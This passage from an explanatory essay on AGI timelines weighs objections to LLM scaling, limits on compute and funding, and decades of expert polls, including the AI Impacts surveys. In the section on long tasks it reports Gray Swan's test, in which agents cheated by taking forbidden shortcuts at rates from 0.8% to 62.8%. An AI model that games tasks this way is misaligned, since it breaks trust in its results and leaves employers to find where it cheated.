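No system could have copied these results from its training data, because they were new. Wolf's second premise may be true, but the first was a poor guide to what models would do once developers also rewarded them for correct proofs, regardless of whether the arguments looked likely.

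It is harder to know how many of the underlying ideas were new. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) describes AI-assisted searches that broke records for elliptic curves, a type of equation, but used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

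People also chose all these problems, most of them decades ago. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test, which is to train a system only on what physicists knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. It would have to notice a flaw in the accepted theory and invent the concepts for a better one. The proofs of 2026 are weak evidence about this ability, and they come from the field where machines can test ideas fastest. A computer can reject a wrong proof in seconds, while a laboratory may take months to expose a wrong idea in biology.

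### Learning after training

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is a favourite text of people who believe in scaling. He wrote that general methods that make use of more computation have always beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Yet he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that he considers LLMs a dead end. His reason is that they imitate what people wrote and do not learn from what happens to them. The argument runs like this:

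1. Nobody can teach a machine every job in advance, so an AGI has to keep learning from its own experience.
2. An LLM's weights stay fixed after training, so it cannot learn lastingly from its work.
3. Further training on each new experience would damage what it already has.
4. An AGI therefore needs a different method of learning.

Sutton has experimental support for step 3. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. The network gradually lost its ability to learn, and its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a very simple model achieves. Resetting a few of its least useful units at a time prevented the decline, so this problem may be solvable, but these networks were tiny compared with an LLM. Networks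 also have an older problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge.

Developers mostly avoid both problems by not changing the model's weights. Instead, the model keeps recent material in its context, the text it can consult while working, and can write notes to read later. A context of a million tokens (pieces of words) holds roughly 750,000 English words. An agent that read and wrote 30,000 words a day would fill it in 25 days. After that it would have to rely on summaries, which can record that a client dislikes long reports but are much worse at storing an editor's feel for what to cut.

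GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 once it could keep its reasoning between steps, which suggests that better memory can help. But ARC-AGI-3 is a game, and the result does not show that notes can replace months of experience in a job. AI systems do learn over time, as companies release improved models every few months, but a customer's agent does not learn that customer's business this way. The results of 2026 have weakened this objection less than the others discussed here. It matters most under definitions that require an AGI to learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can.

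### Models of the physical world

LeCun's main objection is that LLMs lack a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of the system's actions. He argues that planning requires such a model, that text leaves out most of what people know about physical things, and that predicting words is therefore the wrong way to train a system. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 10^14 bytes through the optic nerves, at roughly two megabytes a second. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large LLM, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

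The comparison shows that text is not the only rich source of data, but the child may not need all those bytes. Most of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and people blind from birth grow up with normal intelligence. The chapter on robots in the AAAI report holds that passive text and video cannot teach a system how to act, but that a body is not strictly necessary for learning how causes work. Its author sees no basic obstacle to human-level machines with bodies.

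LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds world models, so he has not changed his mind. Recent evidence partly contradicts his view. Models now train on pictures, sound and video as well as text. Stanford HAI (2026) describes a test across more than 18,000 videos in which Veo 3, Google DeepMind's video generator, simulated floating objects and solved mazes without training on either task. The same report notes that models good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad still could not reliably read a clock.

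In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A score so far above zero suggests that predicting words taught these models something about physical action. But a 39% failure rate is too high for warehouse work, and real objects are harder to handle than simulated ones. This weakness is a serious obstacle to AGI under definitions that include manual work, and a much smaller one under LEAP's, which covers only non-physical tasks.

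### Reliability over long tasks

LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate. If a system has a chance *e* of making a fatal error at each step, and errors are independent, its chance of finishing *n* steps is

*P* = (1 − *e*)^*n*

A system with a 1% error rate per step completes ten steps without error about 90% of the time, but 500 steps less than 1% of the time. On this argument, even a large reduction in the error rate only delays failure.

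The formula assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If the system corrects a share *c* of its errors, the chance of success becomes (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*. A system that makes errors on 1% of steps but corrects 95% of them will finish 500 steps about 78% of the time. People also rely on correcting their mistakes to finish long projects, since few could write 500 lines of code without making one.

Agents that can check their work have become very good at long tasks. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to turn a human proof of about 15,000 pages into a form that a computer could verify. An automatic proof checker rejected every invalid step, so errors could not accumulate unnoticed.

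Most work has no such checker, so the objection still largely holds there. On the Remote Labor Index, the best model still fails more than half of its freelance projects. Self-checking also doesn't help if an agent deliberately takes a forbidden shortcut. Gray Swan, a security company, tested agents in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. At a rate of 4.1%, an agent that did 50 such tasks would have an 88% chance of cheating at least once. Everyday tasks probably offer fewer temptations to cheat, but an employer would still have to find any result that came from cheating.

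### The case for scaling

The case for scaling rests partly on its past success and partly on the argument that predicting text well requires some grasp of whatever produced it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective story that ends with the words "the murderer is". A model that can work out the culprit from the clues will predict the name better than one that relies on how common each name is. Pre-training reinforces any internal machinery that improves such predictions, and a larger model trained on more data can develop more of it.

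Scaling reinforcement learning gives a model more attempts at each problem, and so more successes to learn from. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. In ten attempts, it has only a 1% chance of succeeding at all, so training usually has nothing to strengthen. In 10,000 attempts, it can be expected to succeed about ten times. Training on those successes makes the model succeed more often, which brings harder problems within reach. This is a good explanation of why progress has been so fast in mathematics and programming, where computers can recognise a success. It gives less reason to expect the same in management or design, where success is harder to check.

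People who reject scaling have often underestimated it. Stuart Russell, a contributor to the AAAI report, told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the benefits of conventional scaling had already levelled off. That may have been true of pre-training alone, but the overall ability of AI models has kept rising, by about 14 points a year since September 2024 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best.

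Supporters of scaling have also changed their position. Sutskever, who had been one of the strongest, said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was over and that AI had returned to an age of research, now with much bigger computers. Their disagreement with researchers like Chollet is now fairly narrow. Both sides expect new ideas to matter, but they differ over how many are missing and whether the companies will find them while improving their existing systems.

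### How long scaling can continue

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown at least fourfold a year. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of the world's AI computing power would grow 1.6-fold a year. A share of 2% now would become 21% by 2031. Companies also need chips to serve customers, so the growth of training runs will have to slow towards the growth of chip supply.

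**Power.** Epoch AI estimates that the largest working AI data centre in September 2026, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. If the largest site's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 40% more efficient each year, it will need about 17 gigawatts by 2031, roughly the average electricity use of New York State. Companies can spread the work over several sites, but they would still have to find the electricity.

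The AI100 panel thinks developers are running short of new, high-quality data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning relieves this shortage because models learn from their own attempts, but only for tasks where those attempts can be scored reliably.

**Money.** The AI100 panel also wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way." Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times what it was a year earlier, according to Fortune (November 2026). But its future spending commitments were about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. The company can meet them only if revenue keeps growing very quickly or investors keep funding it. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value in October and November, so a shortage of investor funding may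 be the first of these limits to take effect.

None of these limits would stop progress immediately. Better algorithms get more from the same chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. That was faster than the growth in chip sales, largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents. But growth at the recent rate is much more likely to last three years than fifteen. A forecaster who thinks present methods might suffice should therefore give AGI a higher chance of arriving in each of the next several years than in each year of the late 2030s. If AGI has not arrived before growth in computing slows, its date will depend more on new ideas, whose timing can't be predicted from a trend.

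## Early polls and the answers of AGI researchers

Pollsters have asked researchers when they expect AGI, because arguments about methods alone do not produce a date. Most of the early polls were tiny, and several took place at conferences whose attendees already thought AGI was worth working on.

### The 1972 poll

Donald Michie, who headed the machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh, ran the first known poll of this kind. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found that Michie tried out the questionnaire at a small meeting on Lake Como in June 1972. He then gave it to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field, who estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level".

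Michie (1973) published the answers only as a graph, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Müller and Bostrom's table of the same data lists 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. The table labels these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. Muehlhauser, who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, gives the shares as 27% within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later.

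The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this was further off than in almost all later polls, where the typical answer was thirty to forty years. The earliest poll therefore does not fit the common story that AI researchers have always promised AGI in twenty years. Still, about 59% of the respondents chose dates that have now passed.

The scale was crude, so someone who expected AGI in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. Michie also asked for a single estimate without a probability, so we can't tell how confident the respondents were. He himself wrote that such forecasts had no objective basis and that he could only record opinions.

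### Polls at conferences on general intelligence

By 2006 many AI researchers had become more doubtful. At AI@50, a meeting at Dartmouth College to mark the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people answered a question about the earliest date when machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the results from the organisers, report that 41% said it would take more than fifty years and 41% said it would never happen.

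The answers at AGI-09, the AGI conference of March 2009, were very different. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, polled 21 people there. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and most of the others worked for research organisations or technology companies. All but four were doing AI research. They gave dates for several milestones:

| Milestone | 10% chance (median) | 50% chance (median) | 90% chance (median) |
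|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a school test for nine-year-olds | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Pass the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Do Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

A fourth milestone was superhuman intelligence, which all respondents expected to come last or at the same time as another milestone. They disagreed about the order of the other three. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), one respondent thought a machine would do Nobel-quality work before it passed the Turing test, because passing would require it to hide its superior abilities. Another thought the school test might come first, since better language processing could be enough to pass it without a child's intelligence.

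The pollsters also asked for dates assuming that AGI research received $100 billion a year. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that this moved the answers by only a few years, although a typing error reduced the sum to $1 billion on some forms. Many respondents thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Some expected the money to slow the field because researchers would spend their time on fundraising and administration.

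Twenty-one answers are too few to estimate the median precisely. Even with a random sample of AGI researchers, the true median could plausibly lie anywhere between the sixth-earliest and the sixth-latest answer. These respondents were not a random sample, and they did not answer anonymously. One of the pollsters, Ben Goertzel, was a leader of their community, which may have discouraged pessimistic answers.

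In January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom polled a machine intelligence conference in Oxford and got 35 replies, from about 41% of those present (*Machine Intelligence Survey*, 2011). They set a stricter standard than the Turing test, requiring a human-level machine to be able to replace people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance of such a machine, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. The middle half of the dates given for a 50% chance ran from 2040 to 2080, and two people thought such a machine impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom called the respondents "an already self-selected group" and advised treating the results with great caution.

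Later that year, Goertzel and the writer James Barrat emailed a two-question poll to people who had attended AGI-11. Mills (2018) reports 60 replies from over 200 registrations in *AGI-11 survey*. Nearly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030, and nearly 90% before 2100. Respondents could use their own definitions of AGI, so two who chose "before 2030" may have expected quite different machines.

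### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom's poll was a big improvement, because it put the same question to AGI researchers and to other experts. It went to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

- **PT-AI:** people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most did no technical work, and many were critical of large claims about AI.
- **AGI:** people at two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012. Most did technical work.
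- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- **TOP100:** the 100 most cited living authors in AI. They were older than the average academic, and many were American.

Müller and Bostrom used a weaker definition of HLMI, a machine that can do most professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that such a machine would exist.

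| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance (median) | 50% chance (median) | 90% chance (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI group supplied 42% of the replies, so the poll's well-known median of 2040 largely reflects that group's answers. The average of the four groups' medians, which gives each group equal weight, is 2047. The total of 170 also includes some people twice, because anyone who belonged to two groups answered once but was counted in both.

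The AGI group's 50% date is 2040, compared with 2050 for TOP100. The difference may be less meaningful than it seems, since people tend to answer such questions in round decades, and these two are adjacent. The groups' 10% dates differ by only two years and their 90% dates by five. Their average 50% dates, which depend heavily on a few very late answers, are almost identical, at 2073 and 2072.

The two groups differed much more on other questions. About 46% of the AGI group chose copying a human brain in software as one of the approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, while nobody in TOP100 did. The AGI group's median estimate was a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of HLMI, compared with 50% in TOP100.

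People who thought the question foolish may not have replied. Hubert Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, wrote, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check whether this skewed the results, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from PT-AI and TOP100 and pressed them to answer. Three did. The two from TOP100 gave earlier dates than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI gave a later date than its median. Three answers out of 28 are far too few to rule out a bias, and the PT-AI result suggests that there was one. The conference was full of critics of AI, yet its median was 2048, two years earlier than TOP100's, which would be odd if the strongest critics had answered.

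### How much earlier AGI researchers' dates are

The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is larger in public predictions than in Müller and Bostrom's poll. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, collected predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and AI Impacts sorted the people who made them by field. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median predicted year in statements made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The gap was about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty years among the least optimistic. Grace (2015) reports in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher.

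These figures are rough because a colleague of Grace's sorted the people quickly, using what he knew of them and some web searches, and because the statements span at least twelve years. People who publicly predict a date also tend to expect AGI sooner than people who are polled. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a graph of this collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and a series of interviews by the blogger Alexander Kruel.

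A 2018 poll is better evidence that the gap is real. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, approached random attendees at two mainstream conferences and at a joint meeting in Prague on human-level AI, which included that year's AGI conference. They avoided the term AGI and asked when AI could do certain percentages of the tasks people are paid to do. Of the 164 people who completed the questionnaire, 45 had attended the Prague meeting. Those 45 gave earlier dates and narrower ranges, and the difference remained statistically significant after controlling for job, region and gender. Across all respondents, the median date for a 50% chance that one broadly capable system could do 99% of these tasks was 2068, fifty years after the poll.

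GoodAI and SingularityNET, two companies trying to build AGI, ran their own poll at the Prague meeting, which GoodAI had organised. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported that 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within ten years, another 28% expected it to take twenty, and only 2% said never. Rosa (2018) explains in *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018* that the meeting drew over 500 people and included a series of talks for a wider audience. Many of the respondents may therefore not have been researchers.

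### Whether they know more

Grace considers three explanations for the gap. AGI researchers may know more about the subject. They may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people usually do. Or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to go into AGI research. She compares the curves of the two groups' dates to see which explanation fits best, but all three would produce much the same curves.

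Selection alone could produce most of the gap in Müller and Bostrom's poll, even if AGI researchers know nothing that other AI researchers don't. Suppose that half of all AI researchers expect AGI between 2030 and 2050 and the other half between 2050 and 2070, with their estimates spread evenly over those years. Their median is 2050. If the earlier half are three times as likely to become AGI researchers, they make up three-quarters of the AGI community, and its median is about 2043. If only the earlier half join, the median is 2040.

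The numbers are invented, but some selection effect like this is hard to avoid. In the early 2000s, working on AGI could damage a career, so few people would have done it unless they thought it might succeed in their lifetime. Selection also biases mainstream researchers' answers, in the opposite direction. Someone who thought AGI was centuries away had good reason to work on speech recognition instead, and perhaps little reason to think hard about the date.

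At AGI-09, a strong majority of AGI researchers favoured designs that combine many techniques, and most doubted that huge sums of money would help much. Progress since then has come mainly from very large neural networks, on which companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars. This counts against the idea that the researchers' early dates for AGI came from inside knowledge, since people with such knowledge would probably have been right about how progress would come.

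### The dates that have passed

The median 10% dates in Müller and Bostrom's four groups fell between 2020 and 2024, and no machine met their definition of HLMI by then or meets it now. A forecaster who gives 10% chances accurately will see nine out of ten such dates pass without the event, so this doesn't show that the forecasts were bad. But it is a reason to push the remaining dates back. If someone held the AGI group's median forecast in 2012, with the probability spread evenly between each date and the next, and has since learned only that HLMI does not exist at the end of 2026, their 50% date should now be about 2046 instead of 2040.

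She would also have learned much that points the other way. Machines passed the school test well before 2030. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a human and GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a character, picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. That does not quite meet the AGI-09 milestone, since the pollsters told anyone who asked to think of a one-hour test. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs of 2026 are surely Nobel-quality work, although there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and the median AGI-09 respondent gave an even chance of such work only by 2045.

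So a group that other researchers considered wildly optimistic was, if anything, too cautious about individual intellectual tasks. But the respondents probably imagined that a machine able to do prize-winning science would also be able to do most jobs, and this has not happened. One respondent in Sandberg and Bostrom's poll listed "AI mathematicians as good as the best human mathematicians" among the events that would mean human-level AI was within five years. If the proofs of 2026 count, that forecast implies human-level AI by 2031.

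### What four leading figures have forecast

In 2006, Goertzel gave a talk titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines begin to improve themselves beyond human control or understanding. Ten years passed without one, though he could fairly answer that nobody funded the effort he had in mind. In early 2024 he thought it plausible that human-level AGI would arrive in three to eight years, between 2027 and 2032. His predicted dates have moved later over time, which is consistent with his underestimating the difficulty of the project.

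In 2011, Pei Wang gave Kruel very rough dates for human-level AI: 2020 for a 10% chance, 2030 for 50% and 2050 for 90%. He said he meant a machine that works on the same principles as a human mind but need not have the same abilities. This fits his definition of intelligence, but it makes the forecast hard to compare with any other. If language models outperformed people at every job in 2030, Wang might still say that the machine he forecast did not exist. Marcus Hutter does not appear to have published probabilities for particular years.

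Shane Legg's forecast has been the most consistent. In 2011 he told Kruel that human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. He repeated the 50% date of 2028 in a 2023 interview and again in December 2025, when he applied it to what he calls "minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. He expected a machine that could match the greatest human achievements to take some years longer. His 2028 date has held up far better than most forecasts from 2011. Legg has helped direct DeepMind's research all that time, which has given him much better information than most of the AGI community about what large neural networks can do, and a much larger stake in their success.

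## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

The polls at AGI conferences reached a few dozen people each, most of whom already took AGI seriously. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, surveys mainstream AI researchers instead. Since 2016 it has written to people who recently published at leading AI conferences, whatever they work on, and asked them nearly the same questions each time. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the best-known source for what AI researchers expect. Sarma and colleagues cite its 2023 result, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047.

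### How the survey works

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people. According to its *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025 to answer critics, these were all the authors from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal whose contact details it could find. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts paid respondents and sent many reminders, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. It had tested the questions on volunteers, who explained aloud what they thought each one meant.

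In the introduction to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts told respondents that the survey would take around 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses". To fit more questions into that time, AI Impacts gives most questions to only a random part of the sample. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and 774 for full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should have held much the same range of opinions.

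AI Impacts says it also randomises the form of the question. Half of the respondents get the fixed-probabilities form and half get the fixed-years form, which uses 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI. Each person gets the same form throughout the survey to avoid confusion.

### The dates so far

| Survey | Researchers who replied | Response rate | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
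| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | Not in AI Impacts' summary | Not in AI Impacts' summary | Not in AI Impacts' summary |

The HLMI date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences, but this does not explain the change, because researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to those from NeurIPS and ICML, the only venues in the earlier surveys. Chance is not a good explanation either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that, among respondents who had to name years, a difference as large as the one found would have had about a 1 in 10,000 probability if opinion had not changed.

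Forecasts for single tasks moved much less. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Some of the difference is natural because most of the tasks were expected within ten years, but one year in ten is still a much smaller change than the HLMI forecast's 13 years in 38. This suggests that the HLMI answers reflect a general impression of how fast AI is moving more than a calculation of what remains to be done.

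AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024. Its report is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, so some important dates presumably moved earlier again. However, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty moved later. It was 27 years away, or 2050, in the 2023 survey and about 2054 in the 2024 survey, the latter according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI solved such a problem in 2026. The 2024 answers predate nearly all the progress of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

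*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a view about policy, which someone could hold whether they expect AGI in five years or in fifty.

In late 2019, between AI Impacts' first two surveys, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey for *Forecasting AI Progress*. Their definition was a little weaker than AI Impacts' HLMI because it allowed machines that could do *almost* every task. Yet their main sample gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2060, practically the same date as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Either the last few tasks add very little time, or respondents pay little attention to the difference between "every" and "almost every".

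Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey. This group's combined forecast gave an even chance by 2062 in 2016, and by 2076 in 2019. Few people answered twice, so the change was not statistically significant. But because the same people answered both times, the comparison avoids a common problem, that a later survey may have reached a different mix of people. The repeat answers give no sign that researchers were bringing their dates forward before 2020.

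### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent supplies three points, and AI Impacts has to turn more than a thousand such sets into one date. It starts by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers, using a family of curves called the gamma distribution. The probability density, which shows how the chance of arrival is spread over the years, is

*f*(*t*) = *t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) × *θ*^*k*)

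- *t* is the number of years after the survey.
- *k* sets the shape. With a high *k*, the chance stays close to zero for longer before it rises.
- *θ* stretches the curve over more years or squeezes it into fewer.
- Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%.

AI Impacts finds the *k* and *θ* whose curve passes closest to each respondent's three points. It then averages the curves year by year and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

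Suppose that only three researchers had answered in 2023. Nadia gave 3, 10 and 23 years for her 10%, 50% and 90% points, Piotr gave 20, 60 and 140, and Joan gave 30, 100 and 230. With *k* = 2, the probability that HLMI exists within *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/*θ*) × e^(−*t*/*θ*)

This comes within about one percentage point of all nine answers if *θ* is 6 years for Nadia, 36 for Piotr and 60 for Joan.

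| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 2026 | 2033 | 2046 |
| Piotr | 2043 | 2083 | 2163 |
| Joan | 2053 | 2123 | 2253 |
| Average of the three curves | 2029 | 2066 | 2186 |

Nadia gives HLMI a 99% chance of arriving by 2066, Piotr 34% and Joan 16%. Nadia is almost certain it will arrive before then, while Piotr and Joan think it will probably take longer, and the closest of their three medians is 17 years from 2066. But because the probabilities average to 50%, a newspaper would report that researchers expect HLMI by 2066.

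The early end of the combined curve is even less representative. The average reaches 10% in 2029 almost entirely because of Nadia, whose own chance is 28% by then, while the other two are at about 1% or below. Similarly, the real 2023 forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 could have come mostly from a minority who thought it quite likely, so it does not show that the typical researcher saw a 10% chance.

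Averaging curves does protect the survey better than averaging years against a handful of extreme answers, like those that raised Müller and Bostrom's average to 2081. If Joan had multiplied all her answers by ten, the average of the three personal medians would rise by 300 years. The combined curve's median would rise by only about 16 years, because Joan can't lower the average probability for any year by more than about 33 percentage points.

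The fitting step also adds information that respondents did not give. A respondent with the fixed-years form might give HLMI a 10% chance within ten years, 20% within twenty and 40% within forty. She has not said when the chance would reach 50%, and she may think it never will. But a gamma curve always approaches 100%, so the fit gives her a median about 51 years away. The problem is worse for FAOL, because its combined median in 2023 was 93 years away, while the last date on the fixed-years form was usually 50 years away. A date that far beyond the form's range depends on the shape of the curve as well as on what respondents think.

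The 2023 graph has a narrower band around its average than the 2022 graph because its larger sample measures the *average* opinion more precisely. Individual forecasts remained very far apart, so the narrower band is not a sign of growing agreement.

### Every task or every occupation

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) look almost equivalent, yet researchers expected FAOL to come 75 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after in the 2022 survey and 69 years after in the 2023 survey. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether they really expected people to have machines that could do everything better and then "effectively sit on that for several generations" while AI did the AI research.

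Probably few respondents believe that the delay between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) will be as long as the two dates imply. AI Impacts asked different random groups of respondents for each date, so no one had to reconcile them. Answers to another question also suggest a much shorter delay. AI Impacts asked people to suppose that HLMI already existed, and to give the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions thirty years later. The median answer was 60%. Researchers who believe this should expect an even chance of FAOL well within thirty years of HLMI.

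In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and her colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap but suggest several possible explanations.

Respondents were told to assume no major disruption to science only in the HLMI question, so their FAOL forecasts may allow for wars and other disasters. This can't explain much of the gap. The combined HLMI forecast rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, so it was roughly 30% in 2037, when the FAOL forecast reached 10%. To explain the whole gap, respondents would have to believe there was about a two-in-three chance that a catastrophe would stop AI progress within 14 years.

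Some respondents may have read full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point when machines actually take over all jobs. The question told them not to, but people answering a 15-minute survey can miss an instruction. Employers could take decades to replace workers whom machines could already outperform, so this misreading could make a respondent's forecast decades later.

Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". If so, 2047 is a forecast for desk work, which would bring it closer to most definitions of AGI. The evidence for this is mixed at best. Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asked respondents to name an occupation they thought would be among the last that machines could take over. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management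 with 49, and arts, entertainment and sports with 39. Most of these are not manual jobs, although some healthcare practitioners, such as surgeons and dentists, work with their hands. Many respondents seem to have named work like their own.

That question may itself be an important part of the explanation. Before giving an FAOL date, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of the occupation hardest to automate. HLMI respondents were not asked to do this. "Every task" includes the hardest one, but someone who has just imagined a machine doing that job is likely to give a later date than someone who has not.

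If thinking about particular jobs makes people's forecasts more accurate, the FAOL date deserves more trust. But it could equally make them too cautious, because people can easily list the difficulties of their own profession without being able to imagine the inventions that would solve them. Computing and mathematics, which topped the list, are where AI has since advanced fastest. There is no good case for quoting either 2047 or 2116 as the view of AI researchers without mentioning the other.

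The two forecasts are much closer for the near future, with 10% dates in the 2023 survey of 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. They therefore give planners fairly similar answers about whether AGI might come early, but almost no help in identifying the most likely decade.

### A year or a probability

The dates also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, people who named years for fixed probabilities gave HLMI an even chance within 17 years, or by 2040. People who gave probabilities for fixed years implied an even chance within 34 years, or by 2057. AI Impacts weights the two forms equally, and the combined curve reached 50% after 24 years, or by 2047.

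Most respondents probably work out a forecast on the spot and are influenced by the question's wording. Someone asked about 10, 20 and 40 years may feel that a careful person would give modest chances to all three. Someone who has to name a year for 50% can't express doubt by choosing a low number, and may well pick a year that is easy to imagine. These explanations are guesses, and Grace and her colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate.

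The 17-year difference between the forms is larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. The shift is still real, because AI Impacts used both forms in both years. Even the later of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 result of 37 years. Repeated surveys are therefore better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of when HLMI will arrive.

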